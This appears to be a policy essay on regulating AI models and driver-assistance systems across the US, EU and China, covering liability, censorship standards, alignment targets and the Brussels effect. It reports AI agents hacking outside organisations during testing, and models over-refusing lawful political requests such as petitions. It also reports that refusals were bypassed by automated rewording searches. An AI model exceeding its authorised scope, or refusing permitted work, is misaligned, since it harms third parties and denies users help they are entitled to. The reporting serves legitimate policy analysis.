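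One objection to the proposal is that sympathetic jurors might invent fault by a rich company to make it pay. In the final stage, participants learned one of several rules and saw how their percentages changed the payments. Where the rule had a threshold that could greatly change the award, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn of the threshold. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly the 51% needed to make it liable for everything, citing an assurance about data safety that the case did not mention. Overall, the rules with thresholds made an outcome that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely.

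### Who answers for a test that goes wrong?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations during testing. Unlike the customer with the wrong payment, such an organisation never accepted the developer's terms, so a $100 cap does not bind it.

Its other options in the United States are limited. Strict product liability applies to firms that sell or distribute a product, and a developer running an internal test has done neither. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, but generally only if the access was intentional, and it excludes claims for negligent software design. A developer that never meant its agent to leave the test therefore has a good defence. The organisation can still sue for negligence, but much of its loss is likely to be the cost of investigating the intrusion, which courts may reject as pure economic loss. The legal scholar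 Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat training and using advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that the developer would have to pay for the resulting harm however careful it had been.

The EU's product directive may not cover internal tests either, and the AI Act excludes research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when the agent gets out. If the agent obtained personal data, data protection law offers a clearer route to compensation. The people whose data it obtained can claim for distress as well as financial loss, and whoever controlled the processing has to prove that it was not responsible. China's Personal Information Protection Law also presumes fault. In both the EU and China, an organisation that lost only working time or trade secrets would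 have to use ordinary tort law.

Testing is better regulated for self-driving cars than for software agents. California and China both require financial cover before a company tests self-driving cars on public roads, but developers of software agents generally need neither a permit nor insurance to run a test. OpenAI or Anthropic could pay for most accidents from its own funds, but a start-up testing a similar agent might go bankrupt and leave people outside the company to bear the loss.

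## Are AI models already trained towards different targets?

Governments have begun to regulate how finished models behave, even where they do not regulate the tests. A regime can set three things in a model's alignment target: what the model may say, whose instructions and interests come first, and how much risk it takes for whom. A request for help with a petition can involve all three. The model might refuse to discuss the subject. If the user wants to name a local official but the company that runs the service forbids it, the model has to choose whose instructions to follow. It can then show the user a draft or send the petition straight to 10,000 people.

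### What may a model say?

China has the most detailed rules on speech. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

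A national standard in force since November 2025 turns these phrases into test scores. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation, lists 31 kinds of risk, from separatism and age discrimination to leaked trade secrets. Providers must build three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that cover all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
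| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

For the two refusal tests, an assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. If the assessor draws 300 from each, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer. A model that avoided politics altogether would fail, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", which it has to discuss in an acceptable way.

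The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any processing, so a provider cannot pass just by adding a keyword filter to an unsuitable model. The standard also recommends tuning the model on test questions and then retesting it. Providers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting registration. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers are competing so fiercely.

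The United States has no general rule on what a model may say, and the First Amendment would make one hard to defend in court. The federal government uses its purchasing power instead. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. A neutral model doesn't favour "ideological dogmas", and the order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion. A developer may still build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 relies mostly on documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and on a channel for users' complaints, and it sets no pass mark like China's.

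The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published by the European Commission in July 2025, does not prescribe political views either. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to manage four large-scale risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They also write their own specification of each model's alignment target and agree to give it to the Commission's AI Office, including the model's principles, how it ranks instructions and which topics it should refuse.

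OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their own specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec directs its models to take an objective point of view and not to steer users. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be fair to people across the political spectrum and, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself. These aims resemble the executive order's, but OpenAI adopted its objectivity rule in 2024, so the order cannot have prompted it.

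### Do Chinese and Western models answer differently?

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, while the five American models refused no more than 3%. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

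The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training data alone explained the refusals, the prompt's language should matter more than the model's origin. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, whereas weaker technology or different customers should affect all subjects. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 measures. That fits the legal explanation, but it is a single model, and seven of the nine models date from 2023.

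Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as help with a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| | Request set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
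| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave the user a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. The two requests were otherwise the same, so general caution cannot explain the difference.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people in support of the government more often (53.7%) than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (41.7%). Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors had the same priority, leaving much criticism online but removing posts that could bring people together.

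Even so, 41.7% is a high refusal rate for mere criticism. These refusals occurred even though three of the four Chinese models classified 95.2% of the criticism as harmless in this respect when Liu and colleagues asked them to. One possible reason is that a provider risks punishment for a forbidden answer but loses little by refusing a permitted one. The national standard's 5% limit on needless refusals may not help, because its question bank has to cover subjects such as history and culture but does not have to cover requests to draft a complaint.

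Chinese law is the most plausible explanation for this pattern, but Liu and colleagues could not observe how the developers trained their models and do not claim to have proved it. They also counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals, so part of the 86.1% may come from filters outside the model. Two models whose weights anyone can download showed a smaller gap (36.8% for China against 22.2% elsewhere), which suggests that training accounts for part of the pattern. No American law requires the American models' caution about China, which may instead be a way to protect users who could get into trouble for organising there.

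A broader comparison was much less conclusive. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse harmful political requests in particular or harmful requests of every kind. The gap with American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini, so the result depended heavily on which American models they included.

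*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests involving ordinary political claims and claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the ordinary requests but 18% of the critical ones, a drop of 78 points. The drop was 55 points for V4 Pro, a larger model that the same company made under the same law. Compliance fell by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83%) than with the ordinary ones (70%).

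Training data can carry a government's influence to models it doesn't regulate. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese law doesn't explain this difference, but such models learn partly from Chinese state media. Refusals also vary with language, though not always in the expected direction. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. But the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic.

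Language also changes the form of a refusal. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the Chinese models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, for instance by recommending official channels. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would miss these deflections.

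Many of the refusals were also easy to get around. In preliminary tests on a separate set of political requests, an automated search for new wordings got answers to 74.5% of those the Chinese models had first refused in English. A model can therefore meet a regulator's pass mark and still answer requests it is meant to refuse if a determined user rewords them.

### Whose instructions and interests come first?

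OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution has a similar order, but a business that deploys Claude may only restrict or adjust what the model does for users, and may not turn it against their basic interests. For example, a travel company could stop Claude from discussing rival airlines, but could not have it lie about a fare in a way that harms the customer.

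Governments have begun to add their own priorities. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, proposed a contract clause that would prevent an AI system from refusing work on the basis of its supplier's discretionary policies. A federal agency's decisions would then take precedence over the developer's on such matters.

China's rules on human-like companions, in force since 15 July 2026, limit both providers and users. They cover services that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact, but not customer service or work assistants. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. These duties conflict with providers' commercial interest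 in keeping people talking.

If a user seems likely to commit suicide or suffer a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, even if the user would rather keep the conversation private. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. Users who show signs of dependence get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The largest fine that Latham & Watkins lists is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a big developer, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

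New York and California also have companion laws, which require providers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the companion is not human. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares these laws with a draft of the Chinese rules and argues that American lawmakers treat the relationship as the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases, while Chinese regulators see users as vulnerable and want social values built into the design. This contrast describes the rules for adults well, since an American adult can choose a flattering companion that a Chinese provider is not allowed to offer. It fits less well for minors, because California also limits sexual content for them.

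### Do a model's morals change with the language?

Moral dilemmas give some evidence of whose interests a model favours when they conflict. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested models on matching questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgements changed with the language, but their reasoning changed much less. In five of the six languages, it was mostly utilitarian, comparing total benefits and harms. The values the models expressed in a language only occasionally matched those of its speakers.

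A prompt in Chinese therefore does not reliably produce a Chinese moral view. Law and company choice cannot explain much of the variation, because the same model gave the different answers. The text available in each language is a more likely cause. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), which tested five models on 2,170 scenarios in five languages, also found inconsistent answers. Extra training in languages with little available text had an unusually large effect, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that earlier researchers also found inconsistencies when they gave models the Moral Machine's dilemmas in ten languages.

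This matters to anyone who uses a model in two languages. A family that asks in Hindi and then in English about an elderly parent's care could get different advice, although nobody designed the difference.

### How much risk does a model take, and for whom?

Neither China's standard nor the American order specifies how much of a user's money an agent may risk. The EU's code comes closest, but it concerns large-scale dangers, and each developer sets its own criteria for accepting them. By contrast, the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles include an indicative death rate.

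Developers' specifications address risk mainly by limiting what a model may do without permission. OpenAI directs its models to stay within an agreed scope when they act for a user and to limit side effects. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful before a destructive action, because pausing for a human's approval is most likely to be worth the delay then. These rules would help the customer whose agent is about to pay the wrong builder, but they don't specify how the agent should invest her savings.

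Researchers usually measure attitudes to risk with gambles. A common formula for the value that a person places on a sum of money x is

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

where r measures caution and is not equal to 1. Someone with an r of 0 is neutral and values a 50% chance of $1,000 at $500. Someone with an r of 0.5 would exchange the same gamble for a certain $250. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used this approach to compare two models with human participants. Both models were more cautious than the people. For participants in Nanjing and Hong Kong, prompts in Chinese predicted people's answers less well than prompts in English.

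The wording of a choice also affects how models handle risk. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models risky choices in realistic scenarios and then the same choices as bare mathematics. The study attributes the effect to human habits of judgement that models acquire from human language, including a tendency to take more or less risk depending on how the choice is worded.

The largest comparison, by Fish and colleagues, covers models from four American and two Chinese developers. With prizes of $10, many models calculated the average payoffs and picked the option with the higher one. Differences emerged only when prizes reached about $1,000. The models that answered consistently were slightly more cautious than the human participants and differed less from one another.

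Models from the same developer tended to have similar scores. Most of Anthropic's were fairly bold in a questionnaire about activities such as skydiving but cautious in large gambles, while xAI's ranked about the same in both. These companies work under the same national law, so their training choices are the likelier cause of the difference. Comparing countries would be harder. Of the seven newer models Fish and colleagues added, the two that failed their checks for competence and consistency were Chinese, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

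### Should an agent copy its user's attitude to risk?

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, argue that developers should decide deliberately whose attitude to risk an agent follows. They describe three possible rules, which they take from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. An agent could defer to its user, follow a standard that someone else sets, or adopt any attitude within reasonable limits.

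The choice depends partly on why people value caution. Suppose a cautious client learns that her adviser staked her retirement savings on a wild bet, which happened to pay slightly more than a safe investment. If she values caution only as a way to make money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about not having her savings gambled, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer, and deference makes more sense. Deference also suits an assistant that writes emails or arranges meetings in her name, because other people will see its conduct as hers.

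Deferring to a user's attitude to risk can leave her worse off. Someone who always chooses the safest investment is likely to have much less money at retirement, so human advisers often steer clients towards a mixed portfolio. An agent that did the same might serve its user better but give her less control. There are also limits to what anyone may ask of an agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues would not let a self-driving car copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

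Current models seem to adapt very little to the boldness of the person they are advising. Fish and colleagues analysed more than 44,000 answers to dilemmas that people had written about their own lives. A model that scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of boldness recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. When the person who wrote the dilemma scored one point higher, models recommended the riskier option about 3 percentage points more often, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But nobody had told the models how bold each person was, so a model with that information might adapt more.

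An agent would also need a way to learn its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's choices between hypothetical gambles predict their real choices poorly, and that different methods of measuring the attitude give inconsistent results. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, people's answers to a questionnaire predicted which advice they preferred, but their choices between gambles did not, even though some of them won real money. Asking users a few plain questions about what they would do may therefore work better than offering them gambles.

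An agent should match a user's risk tolerance only for risks the user would knowingly take. Someone who buys volatile shares still wants the agent to check the account number before paying a builder. If skipping that check counted as matching the user's risk tolerance, the developer could blame its own mistakes on the user.

### Could a model simply follow the law?

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes law as a source of alignment targets, which it distinguishes from regulating developers. The AI system itself would comply with the law when it acts, even where the law binds only humans. For example, it would refuse to make a fraudulent claim in an advertisement.

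Developers could use law in two other ways. When its instructions leave a gap, a model could use the methods judges use to apply old rules to new cases. Developers could also base AI systems on legal relationships. For instance, someone who acts for another person owes that person loyalty, and a developer could design a software agent on the same principle.

The main argument for the proposal is legitimacy. At present a company writes the model's principles, usually with little public input, whereas in a democracy the public can see who makes the law and vote them out. Law also contains many compromises already worked out between competing interests. Some legislation and guidance already points this way. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The EU's code lists "lawlessness" among the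 tendencies developers should consider when looking for risks.

The argument from legitimacy is much weaker where the public cannot vote lawmakers out. A model that followed China's rules on speech would be legally aligned in a narrow sense, but Kolt and colleagues rest their case on laws made through legitimate institutions. In the petition experiment, the activity was lawful for the user, and the likely reason for refusing was that the provider itself could be punished. A developer that trains a model to follow the law has to distinguish the rules that bind the user from those that bind the company, or the model may deny people help with things they are entitled to do.

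Law also leaves many choices open. It may forbid an agent from stealing, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should buy a refundable ticket. Legal concepts such as intent are also hard to apply to software. Kolt and colleagues accept these limits and present legal alignment as a minimum that other methods should supplement. This minimum is attractive because most people would want their agent to avoid fraud and theft, whatever else they disagree about.

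### Whose law should it follow?

A self-driving car is in one place at a time and can follow the local rule on passing cyclists, but a software agent can act in several countries at once. Suppose a shop owner in Texas asks an agent to email an advertisement to 500 people in Munich. The agent's developer is in California and its servers are in Ireland. American law generally allows such emails if they are honest and let people opt out, but German law requires the recipients' prior consent.

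Kolt and colleagues list the possible answers: the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is, or where the affected people live. Server location is a poor guide because a company can move its servers without changing anything for the people involved. Applying the law of the user's location would let the Texan send emails that the recipients' law forbids. When an agent harms other people, the law of the place where the harm occurs is a sensible default. It protects people who never chose to deal with the agent, and European courts already use a similar rule for many accidents and for unfair advertising.

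A developer might prefer the simpler policy of obeying the strictest law that could apply. This would work for the advertisement, because the agent would not send it, but it works badly for political speech. If a Chinese student in Berlin wants help with a lawful petition to the city government in Shanghai, the policy would apply Chinese limits on speech in Germany. The law where people are located is usually the better default for what they may read and write, though someone abroad whom they defame may still have a claim.

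Whichever rule the developer chooses, the agent must still apply it correctly. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents location data, an up-to-date database of each country's laws and instructions for choosing between them, and then testing whether they choose correctly. This could work for the emails to Munich. But if the developer had trained the refusal into the model's weights, the model might still refuse the student in Berlin, where Chinese law does not require it to.

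## Do firms build one system for the world or one for each jurisdiction?

If a model refuses to help a student in Berlin because of Chinese law, it is applying one country's rule in another. Whether this happens depends on whether the maker sells one version everywhere or adapts it to each market.

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gives the best-known account of how rules spread. A company that changes its product to meet EU rules often sells the changed product worldwide, because making one version costs less than making two. Foreign governments may then copy the EU's rules, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them.

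In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) lists five conditions for the effect. The table applies them to cars and AI models.

| Condition | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | The EU, the US and China all qualify | All three qualify, but a developer can launch elsewhere first |
| Officials able to enforce the rules | Strong where a maker needs approval before sale | Newer and less tested |
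| Strict rules | The strictest regulator varies by topic | China is strictest on speech, the EU on personal data |
| Buyers who cannot move to escape the rules | Yes | Mostly |
| A product that is costly to split | True of hardware, rarely of software | True of training, rarely of features |

Bradford considers the last condition the most useful for explaining why some companies follow one rule worldwide and others don't. Following different rules in different countries may be technically difficult or too expensive, or the law may prevent it, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete one country at a time. None of these obstacles is large for a speed setting in a car that can detect which country it is in.

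### One driver-assistance system in three markets

Tesla sells different versions of its system in the three markets, although all of them are driver assistance. The system can steer, brake and change lanes on city streets and motorways while the driver watches the road.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving, since October 2026 | Tesla Assisted Driving, since May 2026 |
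| Approval | None needed before sale | Dutch approval in April 2026; ten states by November | "Partial approval"; rollout of city driving began on 4 December 2026 |
| Driver's hands | No federal rule keeps them on the wheel | May leave the wheel but must be free to take it | Must stay on the wheel |
| Example of a setting or limit | Five speed modes, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max" | At most 10% above the speed limit | Driver must take over at motorway toll stations |

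The law directly explains the difference in whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. European rules already allow hands-off assistance on motorways but require drivers to hold the wheel on other roads, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). Tesla therefore needed an exemption for new technology, which requires proof that the system is at least as safe as the existing rules demand. Electrek (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted provisional approval after a programme that included 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and more than 4,500 track scenarios. In China, Tesla's system falls under a national standard for combined driver assistance, and drivers must keep both hands on the wheel, according to *Tesla Finally Pushes Its FSD-Based Assisted Driving to Owners in China* (Faisal, 2026).

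The European speed cap came from bargaining. The version first approved by the Dutch regulator, RDW, let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Vimal (2026) reports in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software* that Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. Germany offered its vote if Tesla changed the name and capped the margin at 10%, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla then requested these changes itself and RDW approved them in November. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts.

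On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the change lowers the highest setting from 75 km/h to 55. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres to stop from the higher speed and 19 from the lower one. Pedestrians get most of the safety benefit, and drivers lose a little time. American drivers kept their faster modes, so European pressure changed only the cars sold in Europe.

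Tesla also renamed the system in China at regulators' request, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). The toll-station limit described in TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) may instead have a technical cause.

These differences make it harder to use safety evidence from one country in another. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, warns that Tesla's American and European software are not directly comparable, so a low crash rate in the United States is weak evidence that the European version is safe. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that Tesla used exaggerated figures on the system's safety to persuade European regulators.

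A company can also influence the rules. EU states may vote on the exemption on 15 December 2026, and approval requires 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the population. If they approve it, the Commission must propose changes to UN Regulation No. 171, the general rule on driver assistance, according to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* by ETSC, a road-safety group. ETSC objects that officials would in effect settle future policy in private. Traficom expects the technology to become available to every manufacturer about two years later.

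Chinese carmakers could benefit from that. BYD already sells driver assistance for city streets in China, but a hands-off version for European cities would need its own exemption or a change in the general rule. Redesigning the software would not get BYD into the United States, because a U.S. rule from January 2025 bars carmakers with close ties to China from selling new internet-connected cars from model year 2027, even if they build them in America.

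Hardware is a better test of Bradford's theory than software. China has introduced rules against the hidden door handles that Tesla made popular (Electrek, 2026). Tesla cannot change a handle with a software update, and making two kinds of door costs money. If carmakers worldwide switch to handles that comply with China's rules, Chinese regulators will have shaped products sold in other countries, as Bradford argues EU regulators do.

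### Why do some AI products reach Europe late?

Training a leading model costs far more than adjusting it, so developers usually train one model and vary the filters, instructions and features around it. Rules about training or testing should therefore spread to other jurisdictions more easily than rules about what users see.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread and have more influence than American or Chinese rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives this some support, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to comply with the code has also tested the model it sells in Texas. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own testing policies in 2023, two years before the code, so the EU is only partly responsible for this testing.

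With consumer features, companies have often delayed the European launch instead of changing the product everywhere.

| Product | American launch | EU launch | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy, including training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

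Meta's assistant launched in Europe with text chat only. Meta also used a licence to divide the market for its downloadable models. It released the same Llama 3.2 files everywhere in September 2024, but the licence did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that process images.

Liability for harm did not cause any of the delays in the table. The companies eventually entered the EU market, so the EU kept its power to set conditions there. This is weaker than the Brussels effect because users elsewhere saw little change. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* argues that if the effect fades, the cause will be lawmakers' overconfidence in it rather than a loss of the EU's underlying advantages.

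Western firms tend to stay out of China or use a different model there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold there. Later that year, Tesla planned to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Doubao for voice assistance in its cars in China, while its American cars used Grok. Strictness alone evidently doesn't make a rule spread, since a company that applied Chinese speech rules worldwide would lose far more customers than it would gain.

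### Chinese models abroad

Chinese developers often release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. A foreign company can then run the model without the developer's app or filters, but the model keeps any refusals trained into its weights.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models on its own computers. It reported in September 2025 that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models in the comparison. Many business users may not notice. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, where guests rarely ask about political subjects such as Taiwan.

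Retraining can remove much of the restriction. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics, gathered 40,000 prompts about them and trained the model to answer them. In the company's own tests, the model answered questions that R1 had avoided, and its reasoning scores hardly changed.

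Can Rager, David Bau and colleagues later searched a smaller version of R1 1776 for topics it would refuse to discuss. The model answered freely before compression, which rounds a model's weights so that it can run on cheaper hardware, but refusals matching Chinese policy reappeared afterward. This suggests that the retraining had suppressed some restrictions without erasing them. The researchers found similar censorship in a DeepSeek model that, like the smaller R1 1776, was built on Meta's Llama, so Chinese restrictions can enter a model first developed by an American company.

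Regulators have much less control over model weights than over apps. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over privacy, but that order did not remove copies of the model from other companies' servers.

### Can California set rules for everyone else?

Bradford's theory builds on an older "California effect". Since the 1960s, federal law has let California seek permission for stricter car-emission standards, which other states may copy, and carmakers have often found it easier to meet one standard across the country. California's influence therefore depends on federal permission, which Congress cancelled in June 2025 for several standards, including a phase-out of most new petrol cars by 2035. California sued.

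The University of Turku paper *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a "New California Effect" in privacy and AI. A main example is SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These duties are hard to confine to California because anyone can read a published safety policy, and a developer would struggle to justify testing the same model less for customers in Nevada.

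California has also influenced what Tesla calls its products. In December 2025 the state's motor vehicle department found that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled buyers. Tesla stopped marketing Autopilot in California, and in January 2026 it dropped the basic Autopilot package across the United States and Canada. Tesla also wanted to sell more subscriptions to its more expensive system, so the ruling may not have been the main reason.

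Federal law could end this influence over AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, but that December the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Who pays when the harm crosses a border?

When a foreign driver causes a crash, the Green Card system has an office in the victim's country handle the claim and recover the money from the driver's insurer. The system covers most of Europe and some of its neighbours, and it works because member countries require motor insurance.

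AI has no such arrangement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives a patient harmful advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, but it may have no money. The American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The patient may have to sue in a foreign court, or win at home and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment. These problems arise even in a simple claim, such as the one an Australian mayor considered bringing against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal abroad. The case did not go ahead.

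The EU's product liability directive would usually give a patient in Lyon a defendant to sue inside the EU, but it does not help a patient in Manila.

Tran looks for solutions in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. Nuclear treaties make the reactor's operator strictly liable and direct all claims to it. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of Western Europe, compensation comes first from the operator's insurance (at least €700 million), then from the operator's state (€500 million) and finally from the member states together (€300 million). With these minimum amounts, an accident that cost €2 billion would leave €500 million unpaid.

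For AI, Tran suggests combining strict liability, a single responsible party, compensation funds and international sharing of the largest losses. But the paper stops short of designing an institution, and the obstacles it admits are serious:

- Countries would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.
- A start-up that deploys a model may be too poor to bear all the liability, while the original developer may not control how others use it.
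- High insurance minimums could exclude poorer countries.
- Public money could protect companies' profits while taxpayers bear their losses.
- Rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty unlikely.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on who should be held responsible, because a reactor has one operator at a known site, while thousands of firms can modify the same model. For ordinary losses, a network like the Green Card system would be a more modest start, but countries would first have to require insurance for AI systems.

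### When does a firm split its system?

A firm facing a strict rule in one market can make and maintain a separate version for that market, at cost C, or apply the strict rule everywhere, at cost L. Let π be the profit it expects in the strict market before either cost. The firm chooses the cheaper option unless both C and L exceed π, in which case it stays out or waits. The figures below are invented.

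| Strict rule | C | L | π | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New door handles | $80 million | $30 million | $200 million | One version |
| A cap on speeding | $1 million | $50 million | $200 million | Two versions |
| Limits on data for a chatbot feature | $40 million | $60 million | $25 million | Stay out or wait |

Firms keep one version when the rule affects hardware, a training run or a published document, and when customers elsewhere don't mind the stricter product. They make separate versions when software can detect the user's location and customers elsewhere would pay to avoid the restriction. They stay out of a market when compliance costs more than the market is worth, though they may enter later if the rules become clearer or compliance gets cheaper.

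Liability can make it more expensive to sell different versions in different jurisdictions, because a safer version on sale in Europe can help an American victim prove a design defect. If a Tesla using driver assistance hit a pedestrian in Florida while traveling 40% above the speed limit, the pedestrian's lawyer could tell the jury that Tesla caps the system at 10% above the limit in the Netherlands. Tesla could reply that the two versions use different software, but it would still have to explain why the American version had no such cap.
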